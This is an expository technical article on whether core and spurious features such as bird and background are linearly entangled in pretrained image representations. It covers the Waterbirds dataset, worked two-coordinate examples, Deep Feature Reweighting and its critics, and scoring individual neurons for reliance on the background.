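# Whether spurious and core features are linearly entangled in pretrained representations, and whether a linear map can separate them

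## Core features, spurious features and what "linearly entangled" means

An image classifier built on a pretrained neural network usually works in two stages. The network, already trained on a large collection of images, turns a picture into a list of d numbers, and a small classifier turns that list into a label. The list is the picture's *representation*, z, and each number in it is a *coordinate* (also called a "neuron" or, in convolutional networks, a "channel"). ResNet-50, a convolutional network used in many experiments on this subject, produces 2,048 coordinates. People often keep the network's weights fixed and train only the small classifier, in which case the representation is *frozen*. The small classifier is usually a *linear probe*, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. A property of the picture is *linearly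 readable* if some linear probe can predict it from z.

A representation encodes far more about an image than any one task needs, and some of the extra information can make a classifier less reliable. A *core feature* is information that defines the label, such as the bird in a bird-classification task. A *spurious feature* is information that correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't define it, such as the background behind the bird. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives examples from practice. Most ImageNet images labelled "butterfly" also show flowers, and networks trained to recognise pneumonia relied on metal tokens visible in the chest X-rays. The tokens differ between hospitals, so such a network scores well on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but worse on those from elsewhere.

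If z encoded the bird and the scenery in different parts, one could delete the scenery and keep everything else. Researchers disagree about whether it does, partly because "different parts" has more than one meaning.

### Waterbirds

The standard test case is a dataset called Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which provides a species label and a pixel mask for each bird, and pasted them onto backgrounds from the Places collection. Seabirds such as gulls, pelicans and puffins count as waterbirds, as do waterfowl such as grebes and mallards. Every other species counts as a landbird. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo forest or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear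 on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land.

The bird is therefore the core feature and the background the spurious one. The *spurious attribute* is the annotated value of the background, "water" or "land". A *group* is the set of all examples that share one combination of label and spurious attribute, which makes four groups here. The *majority groups* follow the correlation and the *minority groups* break it. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, list the counts:

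| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| landbird on land (majority) | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| landbird on water (minority) | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| waterbird on land (minority) | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| waterbird on water (majority) | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

In the validation and test sets, half the pictures of each kind of bird have a water background and half have a land background. People often call these sets group-balanced, but landbirds still outnumber waterbirds by about three and a half to one. Balancing the backgrounds within each kind of bird makes the background useless for predicting which kind is shown. In the training set, 85% of pictures with a water background show a waterbird, compared with 22% in the test set, where the share is the same for pictures with a land background.

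A rule that used only the background would get 95% of the training images right and every minority image wrong. Average accuracy hides this, so researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds until it classified every training image correctly. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, and 60.0% on its worst group.

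That result is from 2019, but newer networks still show the gap. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, two models that map images and text into a shared space, without training them on Waterbirds labels. Worst-group accuracy was 51.3% for CLIP and 50.9% for SigLIP 2. Average accuracy was also low, at 74.5% and 72.4%, so part of the shortfall probably comes from difficulty with the categories "waterbird" and "landbird" themselves, not only with backgrounds.

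*SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for deleting concepts from image representations, flags Waterbirds as low-quality because the dataset's two background concepts are opposites of each other, and keeps the Waterbirds results in an appendix. This matters little here, since the argument needs only one attribute with two values. A more relevant concern is that bird and background may be easier to separate when a cut-out bird is pasted onto a forest than in a photograph of a bird in a forest.

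### Readable, axis-aligned, separable

Three different claims hide behind the statement that a representation "contains both features separately".

The weakest claim is that both are *linearly readable*, meaning that one set of weights predicts the bird from z and another predicts the background. This is hardly disputed for modern networks. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) found that a linear layer predicts both well on Waterbirds. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared linear probes with two nonlinear classifiers on 39 attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces annotated with attributes such as "smiling" or "bald". They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random picture with the attribute above a random picture without it. On the frozen features of DINOv2, a vision transformer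 trained without labels, this score averaged 0.88 for both the linear probes and the nonlinear classifiers, so a weighted sum recovers nearly all the information these networks contain about such attributes.

A stronger claim is that the features are *axis-aligned*, meaning that some coordinates encode the bird, others encode the background, and none encode both. Someone who knew which coordinates encode the background could then remove it by deleting them.

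The claim that the features are *linearly entangled* lies between these two. It means that a linear map has mixed the bird and the background across the same coordinates, so another linear map could in principle undo the mixing and give each feature its own block of coordinates. A linear map can also trivially separate the features in an axis-aligned representation, because sorting the coordinates is a linear map.

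Readability does not imply alignment, and there is a short general argument for that. Take any representation z and multiply it by an invertible matrix A, for instance a random rotation. For every set of weights w that worked on z, the weights $(A^{-1})^{\top}w$ produce exactly the same totals on Az:

$$\big((A^{-1})^{\top}w\big)\cdot(Az)=w\cdot z .$$

Probe accuracy can't be used to distinguish a representation in which each coordinate encodes one feature from a scrambled copy in which the coordinates thoroughly mix the features, because both support equally accurate probes.

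Probe accuracy is also weak evidence because a probe can recover features that account for little of the variation in a representation. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, drew pairs of numbers at random from a square, passed them through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and fed the result to an untrained two-layer network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe on its output recovered both original numbers almost perfectly. Yet a linear function of the two numbers explained only around 20% of the variation in the output. For a network of the same design, trained to recover the numbers with a penalty on large weights, it explained above 99%, although the probe does equally well on both networks. When they applied several such tests to six pretrained vision transformers, the results fell in between, with more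 structure than in a random network but much less than in one whose main directions of variation are the factors themselves. A probe that reads the background from z therefore shows that the information is there in linear form, but not that the background occupies a small, distinct region that one could cut out.

### Two coordinates, worked through

The smallest possible example shows what is at stake. Let c stand for the bird, +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let s stand for the background, +1 for water and −1 for land. Suppose the network stores them in two coordinates as

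$$z_1 = c + s,\qquad z_2 = c - s .$$

| Group | c | s | z₁ | z₂ | (z₁ + z₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird on water | +1 | +1 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| waterbird on land | +1 | −1 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| landbird on water | −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| landbird on land | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

Someone who expects the features to be axis-aligned might keep only z₁, but z₁ cannot distinguish the two minority groups. It is +2 for waterbirds on water and −2 for landbirds on land, which together make up 95% of the training images, but it is 0 for both minority groups. A classifier that uses only z₁ must therefore treat those two groups alike. If it guesses at random when z₁ is 0, it gets about half of each minority group right. If it labels all of those images landbirds, which is more accurate because the training set has 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land, its training accuracy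 on Waterbirds rises to 98.8% but its worst-group accuracy is zero.

Dropping z₁ and keeping z₂ is no better, because z₂ identifies the bird in the minority groups but gives no information about it in the majority groups, which contain nearly all the data. Both coordinates depend equally on the bird and the background, so neither is the spurious one.

Although each coordinate mixes the two features, a 2 × 2 matrix separates them exactly. In all four rows, half the sum of the coordinates is (c + s + c − s)/2 = c, and half the difference is s.

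Features can be called entangled even when a linear map can separate them. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, call features entangled when a single output coordinate encodes information from both the core and spurious parts of an image. They swap out the core part, then the spurious part, and compare how much the coordinate changes each time. A coordinate counts as entangled if the core part's share of the total change is near 50%. In the example, flipping c changes z₁ by 2 and so does flipping s, so the core share is exactly 50%. The pair (z₁, z₂) is therefore maximally entangled by this measure, even though one matrix multiplication separates c and s. Evidence that single coordinates mix core and spurious information is thus evidence against axis alignment, but it leaves open whether a linear map could separate the two.

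### The split as a matrix

Real representations hold much besides a bird and a background, such as the bird's pose and the light. Darbinyan and colleagues accordingly look for a split into three parts: one for the label, one for the spurious feature, and a residual with whatever else it takes to reconstruct z. The sizes of the parts add up to d. Written as a matrix, the split is

$$
Az=\begin{pmatrix}A_{\text{label}}\\ A_{\text{spurious}}\\ A_{\text{residual}}\end{pmatrix}z=\begin{pmatrix}z_{\text{label}}\\ z_{\text{spurious}}\\ z_{\text{residual}}\end{pmatrix}.
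$$

Each row of A contains d weights, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of all the old ones. In the two-coordinate example, the label row is (½, ½), the spurious row is (½, −½), and there is no residual. If A is invertible, the split loses no information.

The split separates the two features only if a probe can read the bird type from the label part and no linear classifier can predict the background from that part better than a constant guess. The second condition is called *linear guardedness*. Testing it requires data where bird type and background are independent. In the Waterbirds training set, bird type predicts the background 95% of the time, so even a perfect label part would fail the test. The residual needs checking too, because deleting the spurious part would not remove any second copy of the background in the residual.

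The split is not unique, because mixing coordinates within the label part, or within any other part, leaves the parts separated. A is also large. For ResNet-50 it has about 4.2 million entries, while the training set has 4,795 images, of which 240 break the correlation. Even if a separating matrix exists, this data may not be enough to find it.

Nor do the two features have to lie at right angles. In the example above they happen to. The bird moves z along (1, 1), the background moves it along (1, −1), and those directions are perpendicular. Now suppose instead that the bird moves z along (1, 0) and the background along (1, 1), an angle of 45 degrees:

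$$z=c\,(1,0)+s\,(1,1)=(c+s,\;s).$$

A linear map can still separate the features, since z₁ − z₂ = c and z₂ = s. The weights that read the bird, (1, −1), are perpendicular to the background's direction, (1, 1), but not to the bird's own. In general, the direction that *reads* one feature must be perpendicular to the direction along which the network *writes* the other. The two writing directions can meet at any angle as long as they are not parallel.

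The difference between reading and writing has practical effects. A common way to delete a concept, which Zaigrajew and colleagues use throughout their benchmark, is to choose a vector v of length 1 and subtract the part of z that lies along it:

$$\bar z = z-(v\cdot z)\,v .$$

With v along (1, 1), the direction in which the background is written, this gives (c/2, −c/2). The background is removed, and the bird's component keeps about 71% of its length. With v along (0, 1), the weights that read the background perfectly, it gives (c + s, 0). This leaves only the useless z₁ from the earlier example, which still contains the background, because the second coordinate that could have cancelled it is now zero.

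A linear map can delete the (1, 1) direction without shortening the bird component. A *subspace* is the set of all weighted sums of a few chosen directions. A *projection* is a linear map that deletes one subspace, its kernel, and leaves vectors in another, its range, unchanged. The projection that deletes (1, 1) and keeps (1, 0) maps z to (c, 0). The subtraction formula is the special case in which the kernel and range are perpendicular.

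Measured directions in real networks are rarely perpendicular. For each CelebA attribute, Zaigrajew and colleagues took the largest cosine between its direction and that of any other attribute, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. On DINOv2, these largest cosines averaged 0.17 when the directions were the weights of a support vector machine (a kind of linear probe), and 0.82 when they were differences between the average representation with the attribute and without it. Those differences are closer to writing directions, but 0.82 overstates how closely the network's own directions align, because attributes in CelebA occur together. Practically every face with a moustache is male, for example, so the difference of averages for one of these attributes includes part of the other's direction.

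All of this assumes that z is a sum of a bird part and a background part. Zaazou and Thomas tested that assumption on 300,000 composites, each made by pasting a random object onto a random background. They computed the cosine between the composite's representation and the sum of the representations of its object and background. For vision transformers of the same size, it averaged 0.91 in SigLIP 2, 0.82 in CLIP and 0.66 in DINOv2, so the sum is a good approximation in some networks and a rough one in others. Even the high scores somewhat overstate the fit. Zaazou and Thomas note that representations of natural images all lie in a narrow cone, so any two of them are likely to have a positive cosine.

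Additivity also doesn't guarantee that a linear map can separate the features. A network that stored only the number c + s would be additive, but the two features could not be separated because both would use the same direction.

When additivity fails, the features can still be readable without being exactly separable. Let z₂ = s, and let z₁ = c except for landbirds on land, where z₁ = −3. The sign of z₁ still gives the bird and the sign of z₂ the background. But a weighted sum that takes the same value for waterbirds on water and on land must give z₂ no weight. It is then a multiple of z₁, which is −1 for landbirds on water and −3 for landbirds on land. Every weighted sum that reads the bird therefore also carries some information about the background. A classifier that uses only the sign of z₁ would still classify every bird correctly, so imperfect separation need not mean poor worst-group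 accuracy.

### Four views

Researchers disagree about which of these pictures fits real networks. Kirichenko and colleagues hold that ordinary training already makes the core feature usable, so it is enough to retrain the last layer on a small set of images in which the background does not predict the label. Another view is that many individual coordinates are clearly more related to the bird or to the background, so one can sort them and drop those most related to the background. Darbinyan and colleagues found that this partly works for ResNet-50 and RegNetY, both convolutional networks, but not for DINOv2. Their main hypothesis is that the features are mixed linearly and that a learned linear map, in their case a linear autoencoder, can separate them. Chew and Wang argue that the mixing happens earlier, in the pooling step, which averages each channel over all positions in the image and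 so merges a bird and a background that were in separate positions. If they are right, no linear map on the final vector is enough.

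## The view that retraining the last layer is enough

A classifier may mistake waterbirds on land for landbirds because the representation z holds too little information about the bird, or because the last layer gives the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute such errors to the last layer. They argue that ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over the training set, usually produces a good representation of the core feature even when the resulting classifier relies heavily on the spurious one. If they are right, the two features don't need to be separated.

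### Evidence that the core feature is in the representation

In their first experiment, they trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They then tested each network on normal composites and on the same birds against plain grey. They also reversed the task, using the background as the label and the bird as the spurious feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

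| Match in training | Predict bird: normal images | Predict bird: background removed | Predict background: normal images | Predict background: bird removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 | 77.4 | 93.1 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 | 36.1 | 92.7 |

The network trained without minority images gets 38.4% accuracy on its worst group, and 94.0% when the background is removed. The reversed task shows the same pattern, so on this dataset the networks are not especially biased toward backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a composite image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. That would explain why accuracy rises when the background is removed, since the background's score no longer contributes to the sum.

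A blank background is not quite neutral, however, because a network that relies only on the background will still give some answer for a blank one. A more direct test fits a new linear classifier to the frozen representation and checks whether it can recover the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues did this on "Dominoes" images, which stack two small pictures. The top picture is a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to tell apart but only correlates with the label. The bottom picture defines the label and is harder to classify. It shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. They trained small networks on these images from random weights.

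When the top half matched the label in every training image, the networks' worst-group accuracy was 0%. A logistic regression fitted to the frozen representation on group-balanced data still classified the bottom half with high accuracy for the digits and the clothes. At correlations of 95% and 99%, the regression was nearly as accurate for all three kinds of picture as a network trained on the bottom halves alone.

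Kirichenko and colleagues ran a control that makes the results at 100% correlation less impressive. They trained a network only to tell 0 from 1, then decoded the bottom half of the image from its representation. Accuracy was 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles, although the training task did not require those distinctions. Under perfect correlation, only the accuracy for digits was clearly higher than in this control, at 99% against 92.5%. For clothes and vehicles, the decoder may be using detail that any digit-recognising network preserves.

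There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that retraining the last layer is enough when the spurious correlation is strong. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyses a two-layer convolutional network trained by gradient descent, and shows that it can learn the spurious feature quickly while its response to the core feature barely changes from initialisation. A new last layer on such a network would have little core-feature signal to use. Pretrained networks are better placed, since they may have learned the core feature before being trained on data with the spurious correlation.

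### Deep Feature Reweighting, step by step

Kirichenko and colleagues call their method Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). On Waterbirds it works as follows.

1. Train the whole network on the ordinary training set, without group labels. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
2. Take held-out images whose groups are known, normally the validation set. Keep every image from the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others. Waterbirds has 133 validation images in each waterbird group, so this gives 532 images in all.
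3. Compute z for each image and rescale every coordinate to have mean 0 and variance 1.
4. Fit a logistic regression to these vectors, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

With labels y of +1 or −1, step 4 chooses weights w and an intercept b that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)}\big)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j| .$$

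The first term penalises wrong or low-confidence predictions. The second, an ℓ1 penalty, pushes many weights to exactly zero. Its strength, λ, is the only setting to tune. To choose it, the method fits the last layer on one half of the validation set with different values of λ and compares the results on the other half. The final fit uses both halves.

The penalty matters because there are 2,048 weights and only 532 images. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 87.7% to 92.9%. Averaging three fits raised the CelebA figure from about 85% to 88.6%. The result is still one linear classifier, since an average of weighted sums is a weighted sum. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) improved DFR on Waterbirds by whitening z first, but saw no significant gain on CelebA or on text.

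Kirichenko and colleagues tested DFR on two image datasets and two text datasets. In CelebA, the label is whether a person is blond and the spurious attribute is gender. Blond men make up 1% of the training set. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" correlate with contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to classify whether an online comment is toxic, and toxicity correlates with mentions of groups such as women or Muslims. They used BERT, a pretrained language model, for the text tasks.

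They compared DFR with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues proposed alongside Waterbirds. Group DRO trains the entire network to reduce the loss on the group with the highest loss, and it needs a group label for every training example. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DFR | Group DRO |
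|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 (98.1) | 92.9 (94.2) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 46.9 (95.3) | 88.3 (91.3) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 (82.8) | 74.7 (82.1) | 77.7 (81.4) |
| CivilComments | 55.6 (92.1) | 70.1 (87.2) | 69.9 (88.9) |

DFR roughly matches group DRO while changing only the last layer. Average accuracy falls because the average weights groups by their share of the training set, where the background predicts the label well. The comparison favours DFR in one respect, because it fits weights to validation data that group DRO uses only for tuning.

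Fitting the new layer to a balanced part of the training set gives lower worst-group accuracy, 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the network having already fitted the minority images in that set, so that their representations no longer resemble those of new minority images. When they trained the network without the minority groups and used those groups only to retrain the last layer, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 21.7% before retraining to 89.0% after. Minority examples are thus needed only for retraining the last layer. Because DFR needs them there, Zaazou and Thomas leave it out of their comparison on a version of Waterbirds that has none.

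Balance in the held-out data seems to account for most of the benefit of retraining the last layer. Earlier work had reported gains even when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the network and for the last layer, while holding the amount of data for each constant. Retraining helped substantially only when the last layer's data was better balanced than the network's, and it hurt when the last layer's data was worse balanced. Worst-group accuracy after retraining was also close to that of a network trained from the start at the last layer's ratio. They used ResNet-50 and BERT, so newer networks may differ. The finding fits Kirichenko and colleagues' account well, because if the network learns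 much the same representation whether or not its training data is balanced, the outcome should depend on the balance of the data used to retrain the last layer.

### Which networks make the core feature readable

Because DFR fits the last layer in the same way for every model, it can also be used to compare their representations. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used it to test whether methods such as group DRO improve the representation or only the last layer. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After they refitted both last layers with DFR, the accuracies were 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no robust training method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after this step. DFR also failed to improve the best group DRO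 models, which suggests that group DRO had already found a nearly optimal last layer and had done little to improve the representation.

The choice of pretrained network mattered far more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, and found that those with the highest average accuracy before retraining also had the highest worst-group accuracy after DFR. Convolutional networks and vision transformers followed the same trend. A ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, reached worst-group accuracies of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA after pretraining on the larger ImageNet-22k collection. Strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights throughout the network) and early stopping made little difference once they had refitted the last layer.

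These experiments also weaken the evidence from Waterbirds, one of the main supports for this view. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet but not on the Waterbirds training images still reached 88.2% with a new last layer, and training one ConvNeXt on Waterbirds raised its score only from 94.0% to 94.3%. ImageNet-22k includes many of the bird species as classes. Waterbirds results therefore reflect pretraining more than what a network learns from spurious data, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using the dataset as the main measure of feature learning.

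CelebA is better evidence for the original claim. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new last layer for CelebA and obtained 73.1% on ImageNet features alone, 85.0% on a network trained on CelebA from random weights, and 88.3% on a network that was pretrained and then trained on CelebA. Training on the spurious data must have taught the network a good deal about hair colour. On Waterbirds, which has a far smaller training set, a network trained from random weights reached only 53.9%.

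Izmailov and colleagues then fitted a linear probe to the spurious attribute. On ResNet-50s trained to classify the birds, the probe predicted the background with a worst-group accuracy of about 91%, similar to the accuracy for the bird. So both features are linearly readable from the same kind of network, and training on bird labels doesn't remove information about the background. On CelebA, but not on the bird data, the spurious attribute, gender, became harder to read from many of the models during training, though it did not disappear.

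Results with current backbones are mixed. Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *A^2*, applied DFR to frozen DINOv2 vision transformers with 21 million, 86 million and 1.1 billion parameters. They tested it on Waterbirds; Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of dog breeds on misleading backgrounds; and two sets of animal photographs from the MetaShift collection. The last column shows results for an ordinary linear probe fitted without group labels. All figures are worst-group accuracies, except those for MetaShift Animals, which are worst-class accuracies.

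| Benchmark | DFR, 21M | DFR, 86M | DFR, 1.1B | Ordinary probe, 1.1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.4 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 92.8 |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 74.9 | 84.5 | 89.9 | 77.7 |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 49.9 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 52.4 |
| MetaShift Cat vs. Dog | 54.5 | 65.9 | 74.2 | 76.8 |
| MetaShift Animals | 72.0 | 73.5 | 76.6 | 75.9 |

On Waterbirds, DFR has almost nothing left to fix in the largest model. It helps a lot on Spawrious, barely helps on MetaShift Animals, and gives slightly worse results on cats and dogs. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that z lacks a good direction. In MetaShift Animals, for instance, each class appears at test time in contexts that are missing from its training images, and balancing the known contexts gives a classifier no information about how to ignore new ones.

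Another comparison suggests that the representation itself is part of the problem. Rammohan and colleagues cropped each image around the places where the smallest model's attention was strongest, passed the crops through the same frozen model, and applied DFR to the result. Accuracy rose from 49.9% to 64.6% on many-to-many Spawrious and from 54.5% to 67.7% on cats and dogs. Some of the gain may have come from giving the classifier two crops' worth of coordinates, but much of it probably came from removing background before the network could mix it with the animal. Chew and Wang's proposal to replace the pooling layer has a similar aim.

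### What a good readout proves about entanglement

DFR's 93% worst-group accuracy shows that there is a direction w for which the sign of w·z + b identifies the bird correctly in nearly every case, whatever the background. It doesn't show that each coordinate encodes only one feature. In the earlier example with z₁ = c + s and z₂ = c − s, DFR would give the two coordinates equal weight and score 100%, although each coordinate mixes c and s equally.

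Nor does a perfect score mean that w·z is free of the background. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 in the same example give

$$1.5\,(c+s)+0.5\,(c-s)=2c+s .$$

This total is +3 for waterbirds on water, +1 for waterbirds on land, −1 for landbirds on water and −3 for landbirds on land. Its sign always matches the bird type, so worst-group accuracy is 100%. But guessing "water" when the total exceeds 2, and "land" otherwise, gives the right background in three of the four groups. With equal groups that is 75% accuracy, against 50% for a constant guess, so this direction fails the test of linear guardedness. Accuracy depends only on which side of the classifier's threshold an image falls, so the background can shift the score a fair amount without causing errors.

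The bird probe and the background probe each give a candidate row of the separating matrix A, but they don't show that the rest of z is free of the background. This may not matter to someone who only wants a robust classifier, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to delete the background and reuse the rest of z for another task.

### The objection from single neurons

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, asked whether DFR stops a model from relying on the spurious feature or only raises its score. They used Waterbirds and ISIC Skin, a set of photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and no malignant case does. To create the missing group, they pasted patches onto malignant images in the validation and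 test sets.

| Group in ISIC Skin | Ordinary training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

The gain that Le and colleagues report, from 64.4% to 85.8%, is for the group that was worst before retraining. By the usual definition, worst-group accuracy rose only to 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch became the worst group. The accuracies alone also suggest that the patch still matters, since after retraining both benign and malignant lesions are easier to classify when a patch is present. If the pasted patches look different from the real ones, the classifier could have learned a new spurious cue from the balanced set.

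Their main evidence comes from activation maps, which show how strongly each region of an image contributes to a prediction. In some benign images the retrained classifier relied only on the lesion, while in others it still responded to the patch, though less than before. They then examined single neurons and found three kinds. Some responded to patches or image borders and little else, and DFR had set their weights to zero. Others responded only to the lesion. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch instead when one was present, and DFR had kept some of these.

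They also found that DFR had zeroed 96% of the weights on ISIC Skin and 65% on Waterbirds, and took this to mean that DFR had identified many irrelevant features. Much of that sparsity probably comes from the small samples, because a fit with an ℓ1 penalty generally needs no more nonzero weights than it has examples. The balanced ISIC set has 240 images, so at least 88% of the 2,048 weights would be zero regardless of the features. On Waterbirds the minimum is 74% for a single fit, and averaging ten fits lowers it.

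Kirichenko and colleagues have a good reply on the mixed neurons. A classifier that uses a mixed neuron need not depend on the spurious feature, because another neuron can cancel the unwanted part, just as z₂ cancels the background in z₁. Inspecting neurons one at a time can't reveal this cancellation. The reply is weaker for a neuron that switches from responding to the lesion to responding to the patch, because the patch then replaces the information about the lesion instead of adding to it, and subtraction can't recover what was lost. Le and colleagues caution that activation maps may be inaccurate and that their findings on skin images may not carry over to other data.

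Changing the background and checking whether the prediction changes is a better test than either kind of picture. Kirichenko and colleagues had run this test on photographs of nine broad ImageNet classes. They retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images with randomly swapped backgrounds. When they replaced the background of a test image, the prediction stayed the same 92.4% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a last layer fitted to the original photographs. On images that combined an object of one class with a background from another, the share of predictions that matched the background fell from 14.8% to 11.2%.

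Retraining therefore reduced the reliance on backgrounds but left much of it in place, as Le and colleagues suspected. A lack of data probably doesn't explain the remaining reliance, because this time there were up to 45,000 images for the 2,048 coordinates. Reliance on texture was even harder to reduce. When an image had the shape of one object and the texture of another, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified it by shape 21.4% of the time. Fitting a new last layer to images whose textures no longer matched their labels raised this to 34.0%, while training the entire network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

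Le and colleagues suggest two explanations for the reliance on spurious features that remains after DFR. Logistic regression may be a poor way to choose among neurons, or the spurious correlation may have damaged the representation itself. The texture result supports the second explanation, at least for shape and texture in that network, because retraining the earlier layers helped much more than reweighting their output.

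## The view that single coordinates can be sorted and dropped

Retraining the last layer keeps every coordinate and changes only its weight. A cruder approach is to identify the coordinates that encode the background and delete them. This works only if the features are at least roughly axis-aligned, which probe accuracy cannot show.

### Why coordinates might be special

In a purely linear network, single coordinates would have no special meaning. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the example of a two-layer network that computes W₂W₁x. Rotating the first layer's output with a matrix O and multiplying the second layer's weights by O's inverse leaves the function unchanged, so there is no reason for training to favor one set of axes over another.

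Real networks contain steps that treat each coordinate separately. The common activation function ReLU sets negative coordinates to zero, batch normalisation rescales each coordinate, and dropout zeroes random coordinates during training. A later layer can't generally undo a rotation applied before such a step. Brown and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 92% accuracy. They randomly rotated a layer's values before the activation function, froze that layer and retrained all later layers. As they repeated this layer by layer, accuracy fell about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. Such a network has a *privileged basis*, meaning that its coordinate axes differ from other directions.

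Other experiments link this to the activation function. *Network Dissection* (2017) reports that, among 256 channels of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, fewer matched a recognisable concept the further the representation was rotated. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reports no such drop for a ConvNeXt and a modified ResNet-50 at layers without an activation function. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports that activation functions favouring a different set of directions made the representations cluster around those directions instead.

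But a privileged basis doesn't guarantee that each coordinate encodes one feature. Most ducks in ImageNet are on water, so a channel that responds to both ducks and water helps a network recognise ducks. Training doesn't lead to one particular basis either. Brown and colleagues found that even very wide networks did not converge to the same basis when trained from different random weights.

This view is also doubtful for transformers because their layers add their outputs to a running vector, the residual stream, which has no activation function of its own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) classifies the residual stream as a representation without a privileged basis, whereas the channels of convolutional networks have one. ResNet-50's representation is an average of channels that have just passed through a ReLU, while DINOv2's comes from the end of a residual stream. Sorting coordinates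 should therefore work better on ResNet-50 than on DINOv2. The difference may not be absolute, since Brown and colleagues cite evidence that a few unusually large features in transformers line up with single coordinates.

### Scoring coordinates by where they look

Darbinyan and colleagues tested the approach with nearly perfect information about which pixels belong to the background. They used Detic, a model that finds and outlines objects, to mark the bird in every Waterbirds training image. A few of the resulting masks also included a second bird in the background.

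They then measured how much each pixel contributes to each coordinate with a method called Integrated Gradients. It moves in a straight line from a baseline image x′, often a black one, to the real image x, and adds up how sensitive the coordinate is to each pixel p along the way:

$$
a^{i}_{p}=(x_p-x'_p)\int_0^1\frac{\partial z_i\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_p}\,dt .
$$

The contributions of all pixels add up to the difference between the coordinate's values for the two images. With m equal to 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere, the score of coordinate i for one image is

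$$
r_i=\frac{\sum_p m_p\,|a^{i}_{p}|}{\sum_p m_p}-\frac{\sum_p (1-m_p)\,|a^{i}_{p}|}{\sum_p (1-m_p)} .
$$

For each image, a coordinate's score is the average contribution of a bird pixel minus that of a background pixel. The final score is the average over the training images. Darbinyan and colleagues call it "spuriousness", which is misleading because a high value means that the coordinate responds mainly to the bird and should be kept.

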